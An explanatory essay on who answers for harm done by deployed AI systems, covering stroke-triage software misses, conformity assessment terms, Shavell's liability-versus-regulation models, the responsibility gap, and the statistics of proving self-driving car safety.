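# Regulatory approval, safety certification and institutional responsibility for deployed AI systems

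## Who can answer for harm done by an AI system

Societies use approval, certification and liability to deal with the risk that a product will hurt someone. An approval is a public authority's permission to sell or use the product. A certificate is a written statement that the product meets a stated standard, issued by a body that did not build it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. All three are much older than artificial intelligence, and governments, courts and industry now apply them to AI systems in hospitals, on roads and in workplaces. When an AI system does harm, the obvious party to hold responsible is the developer, the organisation that built it, but others have usually judged the system safe too.

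### A missed stroke

A man arrives at a hospital with a weak right arm and slurred speech. Staff take a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels. A clot has blocked a branch of one of the large arteries in his brain, and a surgeon could pull it out through a catheter if someone noticed it in time. The hospital uses triage software that analyses each scan and alerts a specialist when it detects a likely blockage, but it sends no alert for this scan. Scans with alerts go to the top of the radiologist's list, so his waits. By the time she opens it, he has permanently lost the use of the arm.

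The patient is invented, but this kind of failure is ordinary. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven studies of four such programs, covering nearly 11,000 patients, and found that the software caught 87% of blockages, with results ranging from 52% to 98% across studies. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial programs on the same 176 patients at a Korean stroke centre. Each program missed nine of the 53 blockages, including six that both missed. All six were in the smaller second segment of the middle cerebral artery, and in several of these patients neighbouring vessels kept blood flowing past the clot, which hid it. (At least one of the paper's authors works for the maker of one of the programs, though that program missed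 as many blockages as its rival.) It is unknown how often such misses injure patients. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of the evidence on medical AI, cites an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm, but finds no reliable estimate of how often harm occurs.

The developer had a part in what happened to the man because it trained the model, chose the arteries it would cover and wrote the instructions. It may also have bought parts of the product from other companies. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a lung-cancer tool whose developer took its voice-recognition component from another company, so one diagnosis depends on two firms' models.

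The next group after developers is standard-setters, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose committees write the documents that others test against. Their influence on medical AI is patchy. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), manufacturers cited IEC standards for 42% of 691 devices and ISO standards for 37%, and reported no adherence to international safety standards for half of the devices. Some of those manufacturers may have followed a standard without reporting it.

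A certifier may have examined the developer's product or quality management and issued a certificate. An accreditation body may have vouched for the certifier's competence, but neither organization probably knows of this hospital.

Another party involved is the authority that let the software onto the market. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while in the European Union much of the work falls to notified bodies, which are certifiers that member states designate. The FDA permitted the first program of this kind, Viz.AI Contact, in 2018. The developer submitted a study of 300 past CT images that compared the program's performance with that of two neuroradiologists, along with evidence that the alerts reached specialists sooner. The FDA has since permitted others, including a vessel-occlusion triage program that its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists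 as cleared on 18 June. The FDA's permission covers a narrow use. The agency reminded health care providers in a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), that the software can only flag scans and cannot rule out a blockage, and that a physician must still read every scan. It sent the letter because information from hospitals suggested that some providers did not know this.

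The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. It bought the program, decided who would receive the alerts and how many radiologists would work that night, and either trained them or failed to. In this case nobody broke the FDA's rule, since the radiologist did read the scan. The agency stresses that the software removes nothing from her list. But the software can change the order of the list, and moving one scan up moves others down.

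Last comes the radiologist herself, who was the only person in the whole chain to look at the man's scan.

### Four senses of responsibility

Calling one of these parties "responsible" can mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them, drawing on a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A party may have caused the harm, hold a role with duties, deserve blame, or owe compensation or face punishment under the law.

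They suggest a test for causation from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. If the missing alert, the long list and the lack of any rule to read suspected strokes immediately were together enough to delay the man's treatment, and he would have been treated in time had any one of them been absent, then each is a cause. By the same reasoning, the FDA's permission is also a cause, because the program would not have been in the hospital without it. The test counts the conduct of nearly everyone involved as a cause, so on its own it does little to settle who is responsible.

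Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. The developer must test, the hospital must staff its night shift, and the radiologist must read the scans. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (2026) assigns such roles for each stage of the device's lifecycle. The manufacturer must answer first if someone doubts that the training data represent the patients, and together with the hospital if someone doubts that the tool suits that hospital. Porter and colleagues add conditions for a fair assignment, including that the holder can do the job and that it does not conflict with her other duties. A radiologist who must read every scan promptly, and must also deal first with whatever the software flags, may hold a role that fails both conditions.

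According to Porter and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, could have acted otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have failed in a moral duty or in the care that others may expect of her. The radiologist who worked steadily through her list, with no sign that one scan was urgent, was a cause of the delay but is hardly to blame for it. A developer that knew its program was weak on the smaller arteries and kept this from the hospital would be much more blameworthy.

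Legal liability arises only after harm has occurred, and the law sets its conditions. Porter and colleagues treat causation and a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, qualify this slightly by noting that a party can be liable without fault, and even without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The two statements are consistent if liability requires that somebody caused the harm, but not necessarily the party who pays.

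AI software can cause harm and have tasks to perform, but it is not a legal person. Porter and colleagues hold that it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. A person or an institution must therefore bear the blame and liability.

Confusing the four senses causes practical problems. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people hear it as an accusation. They also describe the "liability sink", in which the clinician at the end of the chain bears the legal consequences of decisions that others made, often because she is the easiest person to sue. The opposite worry is the "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly answer for what the system did.

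### Who decides, and whether the product can be sold without it

Most of the terms used to describe role-responsibility for safety checks come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that defines the vocabulary for showing that something meets stated requirements. The table starts with the check the developer controls and ends with those that belong to the state.

| Check | Who decides | What they judge | Can the developer sell without it? |
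|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer | Its own product | Usually, though some laws demand one |
| Audit | An auditor, who reports findings to whoever takes the decision | A product, process or organisation | Yes, unless a certificate or approval depends on it |
| Certification | An independent certifier | A product, person or organisation | It depends on the law for that product |
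| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The certifier | Yes, but the law may accept only accredited certifiers |
| Approval | A public authority | A product, for a stated use | No |
| Licence | A public authority | A person or organisation | Not where the law reserves the activity to licence-holders |

A self-declaration is a developer's statement that its product meets the requirements. It is often weak assurance for risky products. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that authorities and buyers generally accept self-declarations where a failure would do little damage, where penalties deter false statements, or where someone can remove bad products from the market.

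An auditor gathers information and objectively assesses it against the requirements. Someone must then decide what follows from the findings. Hiring an outsider does not by itself make an audit independent, because ISO/IEC treat an assessment by a consultant under the developer's control as the developer's own.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, certification must come from a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. Certification is voluntary for some products and mandatory for others. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of Energy Star, a voluntary US label for efficient appliances. A radio transmitter must have a certificate before sale in the United States, and private certifiers approved by the federal communications regulator issue it. The law can therefore give a private body control over access to a market. ISO/IEC also caution that a statement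 of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a legal guarantee, which matters for compensation.

Accreditation moves the same question from the product to the people who certify it. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the accreditation bodies at the top of this hierarchy declare their own compliance with an international standard, and in some systems assess one another.

Approval is permission. Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as permission to market or use a product "for stated purposes or under stated conditions", and the conditions are as much a part of it as the permission. The FDA let hospitals use stroke software to sort scans; a hospital that used it to diagnose would be relying on a judgement that the FDA never made. A licence resembles an approval, except that it authorises a person or an organisation to carry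 on an activity. The radiologist needs one to practise medicine. (Software companies also call their contracts with customers licences, which is a different thing.)

### Negligence, strict liability and the designer

Negligence is the main basis for compensation claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States. The patient must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused his injury, and that the injury is of a kind the duty covers. A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A claim against the developer would concern how well it tested the program and what it told its customers, while a claim against the hospital would concern staffing and training. Courts may use standards as evidence of what reasonable care required. Ryan and colleagues observe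 that a party that diligently followed good practice can argue that holding it liable would be unreasonable. They also concede that there is little agreement on what good practice is for machine learning, which makes the argument harder both to win and to refute.

Under strict product liability, the manufacturer must pay if the patient shows that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. The dispute is then about whether the product was defective. A program that misses one blockage in eight, and comes with a clear warning that it will miss some, may be working as its developer intended.

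Both rules can support a designer-focused account of liability, which traces harm back to choices made in building the system. The stroke software shows why this account is appealing. One of the programs that Ha and colleagues tested gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and they counted a score of 0.5 or more as an alert. At that threshold it missed nine of the 53 blockages and raised five false alarms among the other 123 patients. By their figures, a threshold of 0.07 would have cut the misses to about five and raised the false alarms to about 25. Whoever sets the threshold, usually the developer, decides how many missed strokes to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms at every hospital that keeps the setting.

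The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, leans towards this designer-focused account. In November it called for laws that protect physicians who use AI products as intended and place liability on manufacturers and vendors instead, as Bettelheim reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). But it would also extend liability to hospitals that require their staff to use a particular product. An AMA brief from earlier that month, described in Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), gives physicians, developers and deploying organisations distinct responsibilities.

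Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) that in most US states the care provider remains liable when an AI tool contributes to harm. Bettelheim notes that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform. Each group would prefer that someone else pay, which is a reason to trust their confident claims a little less. The AMA's position still rests on a serious principle, that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

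That principle does not always lead back to the developer. A lawyer for the stroke patient who relied only on the designer-focused account would ask about the training scans, the threshold and the wording of the instructions, but would have no reason to ask who drew up the night rota or why the FDA found the developer's evidence sufficient.

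## Why liability for developers leaves some harms uncovered

A developer that expects to be liable for the injuries its product causes has a reason to prevent them. It should keep spending on safety until another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of damages. If liability always worked this way, a public authority would have little reason to examine the product before release.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 paper by the economist Steven Shavell that a law journal published in 1984, analyses when liability fails. It compares liability with safety regulation on four factors: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm, whether the injurer might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

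Liability usually makes better use of information than regulation does, because it leaves decisions about precautions with the people who have that information. The developer of the stroke software knows which scans it trained the program on, and the hospital knows its patients, while an official knows mostly what the two of them send in. But a regulator can know something about the risk that the firms do not, as Shavell's more formal *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) allows. For example, the two stroke programs that Ha and colleagues compared missed six of the same blockages. Neither developer could have discovered that overlap from its own results, but an authority with both sets could have.

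Liability works less well when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes or is likely to escape being sued. In a later survey, *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell describes the "judgment-proof problem", in which a firm that can cause more harm than it could pay for has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to engage in risky business. A firm may also escape suit because victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or because each of them loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Many people in the stroke patient's position would blame bad luck. To win a case, he would have to learn that the hospital used triage software and that it raised no alert, and then prove that an alert would have saved his arm.

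Liability has both a disadvantage and an advantage over regulation in running costs. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more in legal expenses and litigants' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. But it incurs those costs only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. Shavell (2012) adds that courts applying a negligence rule should examine each case in more detail than a regulator would, because they look only at cases that went wrong.

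He thought societies had broadly handled risks sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. AI systems don't fit clearly into either group. The developer often knows most about the product, which favours liability, but it may be a small company whose software runs in hundreds of hospitals, and it might be unable to pay for all the harm a fault causes.

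### A precaution that nobody buys

Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $8 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $10 million a year, from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer ought to buy it. Under strict liability, the developer's decision depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

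| Developer | Chance that it must answer for the harm | Most it could pay | Yearly saving in expected damages | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, always held to account | 100% | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Only $100 million in assets | 100% | $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Solvent, held to account half the time | 50% | $1 billion | $5 million | No |

The two developers that refuse have each compared the $8 million cost with what they would save and found the cost larger. Their refusal is rational and not unusually callous.

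Shavell's model expresses this in one line. A firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, h is the harm, y is the firm's assets and q is the chance that it faces suit. Society would want it to minimise x + p(x) · h. The firm therefore behaves as if the harm were only q · min{h, y}. In the example it buys the precaution only if that figure is at least $800 million, since 1% of $800 million is the $8 million price. The two weaknesses also multiply. A firm with $850 million in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit would pass either test alone, but the product is $765 million and it does not buy.

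Whether a firm buys the precaution can also depend on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing, even if an accident happened. The solvent firm that is held liable half the time would then save its entire expected liability of $10 million, so it would buy the precaution. The firm with $100 million would save only $2 million, so it still would not buy it.

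Courts could also raise damages to make up for the injurers who escape liability. According to Shavell's survey, if injurers are held liable with probability q, courts should multiply damages by 1/q. A firm held liable half the time would then owe $2 billion each time, and the precaution would again save it $10 million. Higher damages make no difference to a firm that cannot pay the first billion. For such firms, Shavell lists other remedies, including minimum asset requirements, criminal liability, and liability for a richer party with control over the firm. In this example, an effective minimum asset rule would exclude every developer with less than $800 million, including most start-ups. Insurance helps if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set premiums accordingly, but a firm with $100 million to lose has little reason to buy $1 billion of cover.

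### What a prior check changes

If a public authority makes the precaution a condition of sale, both reluctant developers must spend the $8 million or stay off the market. Their assets and their chances of escaping a lawsuit no longer matter, because the authority acts before there is any harm to sue over. Society gains $2 million a year from each developer, minus the cost of the application and review. If that cost is $3 million a year per developer, the requirement leaves society worse off, even though the precaution itself is worthwhile.

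The check leaves a 1% chance of disaster and does not compensate victims. If the firm with $100 million in assets causes a disaster, its victims go uncompensated for the other $900 million. The check also does not make the developer consider the remaining risk when it decides whether to sell. The product costs society $18 million a year, $8 million for the precaution and $10 million in expected harm. A developer that only has to satisfy the authority pays just the $8 million, so it will sell a product that brings in $12 million. Strict liability would stop it, provided that it could pay. Shavell finds the same weakness in the negligence rule, under which a firm that has taken due care has no reason to limit how much of the activity it carries out.

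This assumes the regulator is right about the precaution. If it cuts the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.5%, it is worth $5 million a year, and each developer wastes $3 million a year on it. If the regulator makes the opposite mistake and dismisses a precaution that works, the two reluctant developers still skip it, but the solvent developer that is always held liable for the harm it causes buys it anyway. Liability therefore provides some protection against a regulator's mistakes, as long as approval does not also block the lawsuit.

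A regulator's standard can also suit the average firm but be wrong for nearly every actual firm. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much harm a particular firm might do, so it sets one standard based on the average. Suppose half the firms could cause $400 million of harm and half could cause $1.6 billion. The required precaution is worth $4 million to society at a safer firm, which is $4 million less than it costs. At a more dangerous firm it is worth $16 million, and a further precaution might be worthwhile too. If the further precaution costs $6 million and cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%, it is worth $8 million at a dangerous firm but only $5 million at an average one, so the regulator does not require it. A dangerous firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take this further precaution even though it is not required.

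These gaps are the main reason for combining liability with regulation. Shavell shows that when the threat of damages is somewhat weak, the best policy combines liability with a lower safety standard than a regulator would set without liability. The lower standard spares safer firms some unnecessary precautions, and liability leads more dangerous firms to exceed it. When the threat is very weak, liability adds no incentive beyond the standard. When firms always face suit and can always pay, the standard is unnecessary. The basic model assumes that firms know their own risks, and it leaves out the costs of running either system.

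### When nobody knows what a court will expect

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason for combining liability with safety regulation. It models a firm that can pay any judgment and always faces suit. Negligence liability can still fail, because the firm must choose its precautions before it learns how much care a court will consider reasonable.

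Their 1987 working paper divides the firm's reward for extra care into an "injury effect", from making accidents less likely or less severe, and a "liability effect", from making a finding of negligence less likely when an accident does happen. Society benefits only from safer operation. The firm discounts that benefit because it might have won in court anyway, but it also values the better chance of winning.

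The firm may then take too little care or too much, depending on the numbers. Suppose the $8 million precaution would cut expected harm from $20 million to $10 million, and the developer thinks a court would find it negligent with probability 60% without the precaution and 50% with it. Buying the precaution would lower its expected liability from $12 million to $5 million. That $7 million saving is less than the $8 million price, so the developer does not buy, even though the precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Now suppose a developer already has the precaution and could spend another $4 million on paperwork and testing that would rule out a negligence finding but reduce expected harm only from $10 million to $9 million. This would save it $5 million in expected liability, so it spends the $4 million even though expected harm falls by only $1 million.

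In this model, firms take too little care when the legal standard is very uncertain, when extra precaution is expensive, or when they expect courts to be lenient. A mandatory minimum always makes firms more careful, so it helps in those three situations and does damage in the others. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treated the case for using liability and regulation together as a conjecture and completed the argument.

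Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a technology so new that firms could not guess what courts would demand. AI developers are in much the same position today, since Ryan and colleagues found little agreement on what good practice in machine learning is. The model therefore gives some support for a minimum standard for AI. Under this model, as under Shavell's, the minimum should be below the ideal level of care, but only if firms that meet it can still be found negligent. The working paper notes that no court at the time accepted compliance with a regulator's standard as a complete defence to negligence. If courts did accept it, firms would do no more than the minimum, and because the minimum had deliberately been set low, they would take too little care.

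Liability can leave some harm uncovered even when a developer can pay all damages, because money cannot fully compensate for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation is only partial and potential victims can influence their own exposure to the risk, negligence liability alone is again inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

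### Harm that nobody seems to deserve blame for

A harm may also be uncovered in a moral sense, if nobody deserves blame for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make this common. In his account, a person can be held responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what she did. These conditions work well for ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible.

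This arrangement fails for a learning machine because nobody can write down in advance everything it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what the lift did. Matthias also describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by allowing more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

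The legal half of this claim is weaker than the moral half, though Matthias treats the two together for most of the paper. Strict liability does not require the manufacturer to have foreseen or controlled anything, so a legislature that wants the stranded executive compensated can specify who must pay.

Critics also reject the moral half. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. A simpler reply is that one can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. Nobody could predict which patient the stroke software would miss, but its developer knew it would miss some and chose to sell it for a purpose in which misses cripple people. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type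 without properly advertising the dangers. He calls that "a different point", but it seems to be the main one for deciding whom to blame.

The reply does not close the gap entirely. A system may fail in a way nobody foresaw, after tests any sensible person would have thought sufficient, and then no one may be to blame. But that was true of older machines too. Matthias himself describes a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm through nobody's fault, and observes that society bears the loss in such accidents. A patient injured this way needs compensation more than a finding of fault.

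Prior approval directly affects the decision to sell. If an authority demands error rates for the smaller arteries before it allows the software on the market, the developer has to measure and formally acknowledge a risk it might plausibly have overlooked. If the software later misses a clot there, the developer will find it hard to say that it could not have known about the risk.

### Many hands

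Sometimes there is enough knowledge and control, but they are spread among so many people that each can point to the others. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. He wrote that because many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He was dissatisfied with blaming whoever is at the top and with blaming the organisation as a whole. He proposed asking what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her.

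Porter and colleagues consider AI a more severe case of the same problem. Approval involves still more people: the reviewers, their managers and the experts they consult. Whether this makes matters worse depends mostly on record-keeping. If the file records who judged the evidence on small arteries sufficient and why, one more person can be asked to explain. If it records only the approval, the developer gains an excuse and the public doesn't learn who judged the evidence or why.

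### Whether approval lightens the developer's share

The developer would excuse itself by saying that a public authority reviewed and approved the product, so part of the responsibility has moved to the authority. This excuse assumes that responsibility is a fixed sum, so one party can have more only if another has less.

Compensation is roughly a fixed sum divided among those who owe it. If a patient's loss is worth $2 million, every dollar that the hospital pays is a dollar that the developer need not. But two people can each be fully to blame for the same injury, and adding a third does not reduce the blame on either. Suppose the developer knew that its program was weak on the smaller arteries and hid this from the authority, and the official in charge approved the file without reading it. The official behaved badly, but it would be odd to conclude that the developer behaved any better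 than it would have done with a diligent official.

Approval can legitimately reduce a developer's blame by changing what the developer could reasonably believe. A developer that disclosed everything and passed a thorough review by people with no stake in the product has better grounds than before for thinking the product safe. If a defect nobody suspected later injures someone, the review partly excuses the developer. That excuse depends on the quality of the review and on the developer's honesty. A company that knows more than the authority cannot learn from the authority's approval that its product is safe.

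The worry about dilution is stronger as a prediction about behaviour, because a developer that expects an official to check its work may check less carefully itself. Suppose a developer catches 90 of every 100 serious defects and an authority catches 90% of the rest, so that one gets through. If the developer relaxes and catches only 50, five get through, which is still fewer than the ten that would have got through with no authority. But if the authority catches only 30% of what reaches it, and the reassured developer catches 80, then 14 get through, which is more than with no authority. This suggests that the main danger is a weak check that developers believe is strong. The figures are invented, and they assume that the authority does not share the developer's blind spots, which is optimistic if both rely on the same tests.

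### What an approver can be blamed for

Porter and colleagues count regulators and certification bodies among the institutions that can be morally responsible, and they hold that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. So an approver's responsibility, like a developer's, should depend on what it knew, what it could have found out, and whether it had the power to refuse.

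*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require approval for frontier models, retells two episodes from American drug regulation that show how a regulator's responsibility depends on its power to demand evidence of safety before a product is sold. In 1937 the company S. E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could not be blamed for letting the product onto the market, because the law gave it no power to demand evidence of safety first. Congress granted that power in 1938, though the FDA then had only 60 days to reject a drug. A quarter of a century later the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey rejected thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. If she had approved it, people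 could fairly have asked her why, because the FDA by then had the power to refuse.

What an approver could have found out is usually the hardest of the three conditions to judge. The comparison by Ha and colleagues, which exposed misses in the smaller arteries, appeared in 2026, so an official who approved a stroke program in 2018 could not have read it. She might still be at fault for not asking the developer to report its results for each artery separately, if that was an easy and obvious question at the time. If she had only a few weeks to handle it along with many other applications, some of the blame belongs to whoever set the deadline and the budget. If the developer falsified its results, she may have done nothing wrong.

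The approver is responsible only for the use it approved, until it has reason to think that hospitals are misusing the product. It then has to choose whether to speak up, and people can blame it for staying silent.

### The case against prior approval

Approval takes time, and people may suffer while they wait. Suppose that each good stroke program saves 100 patients a year from permanent disability, that one program in ten is bad, and that a bad one disables 500 people before it is withdrawn. A year-long review that caught every bad program would prevent an average of 50 disabilities per application but cause 90 by delaying the good programs. If a bad program would disable 2,000 people, the same review would prevent 200 disabilities and be worthwhile. Prior approval therefore makes most sense when failures would be large or slow to be noticed. When they would be small and quickly noticed,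 a shorter review may be better than a thorough one.

Officials may not strike this balance well, because they will hear about only one kind of mistake. A patient injured by an approved program can complain to a newspaper, but one who would have recovered with a program still awaiting approval will probably never know. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter American drug law of 1962 had reduced the supply of new drugs so much that patients lost more than they gained. New drugs were becoming rarer in Britain too, so the law probably explains only part of the decline. The bias he described is still real and has no complete remedy, but an authority can reduce it by approving a product for a narrow use first and widening the use as evidence comes in. Liability has the same defect, since a developer that fears ruinous damages may keep a good product off the market.

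The remaining objection is that approval protects large companies from small ones. A review that costs $5 million takes 5% of the assets of a company with $100 million, but only 0.05% for a company with $10 billion. *Certified Safe* reports that heads of AI companies have publicly supported approval for frontier models. They may be sincerely concerned, or they may expect the process to be harder for their competitors. The proposal itself lists keeping the regulatory burden low as one of its five main challenges.

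Some of the small company's disadvantage is the loss of an advantage it should not have had. In the worked example, a developer with $100 million in assets that skips the precaution creates $20 million of expected harm each year and expects to pay $2 million of it. Its victims bear the other $18 million. A solvent competitor that pays for all the harm it causes has no such advantage, and a rule that makes both companies buy the precaution removes part of the difference. The cost of the review itself is a separate disadvantage, which falls hardest on small developers whether or not their products are dangerous.

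## What evidence a safety certificate rests on

People can fairly blame a certifier only for what it could have found out, and that depends on what it examined. Most certifiers see test results, technical documents and records of how the developer built the product, and sometimes they try the product themselves. The test results usually come from the developer, as they did for the first stroke program, so the certifier often has to judge an experiment it did not run.

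*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers manage safety risks in older industries such as aerospace. They start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace it back to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve. They then add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer does much of this analysis and outsiders scrutinise it, generally more independently when the potential harm is greater.

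Software has no mechanical parts that can fail, so standards require a more rigorous development process and deeper checks where a failure would be worse. A certifier that examines the process learns whether the developer reviewed its code and followed up on failed tests. These practices make serious defects less likely, but nobody can use them to calculate how many defects remain. McDermid and colleagues add that engineers long assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended. But a stroke-detection program can run as designed and still miss clots in arteries that its developer left out of the training scans.

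### What a clean record can prove

A tester who has seen no failures cannot conclude that failures never happen, but can work out how common they might still be. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value satisfies

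(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering this bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the US traffic death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

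The required distance depends on the level of confidence demanded. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance from 275 million miles to about 64 million. Both figures assume that the cars cause no deaths. They calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which the cars would kill 96 people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. Under an exact calculation for small counts, the required distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million with one and 1.6 billion with ten.

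Failures that happen more often take much less driving to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving just under four million miles without an injury.

### The mileage since then

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, the robotaxi operator Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, more than double the 127 million through September 2025 reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

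If nobody had died in crashes involving these cars, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the 2013 human rate. But Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it says it has not driven far enough to compare them. The national benchmark is also a poor match, since it includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city surface streets. The death rate also depends on which deaths are counted. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. Waymo's method cautiously includes crashes regardless of fault, but a passenger judging how well the software drives might reasonably exclude this one.

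The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports that its cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Even allowing for chance, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is roughly 0.03 such crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. The true count may be higher because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time, but it would have to be many times higher to erase the difference.

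Outside researchers have partly confirmed Waymo's safety claims. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge case by case which crashes those were, and kept only 22% of the 736 they considered across all companies.

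The choice of crashes to count can change the ranking of cities. The IIHS study found a crash reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles. Waymo's figures for injury crashes, which cover a longer period, show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%).

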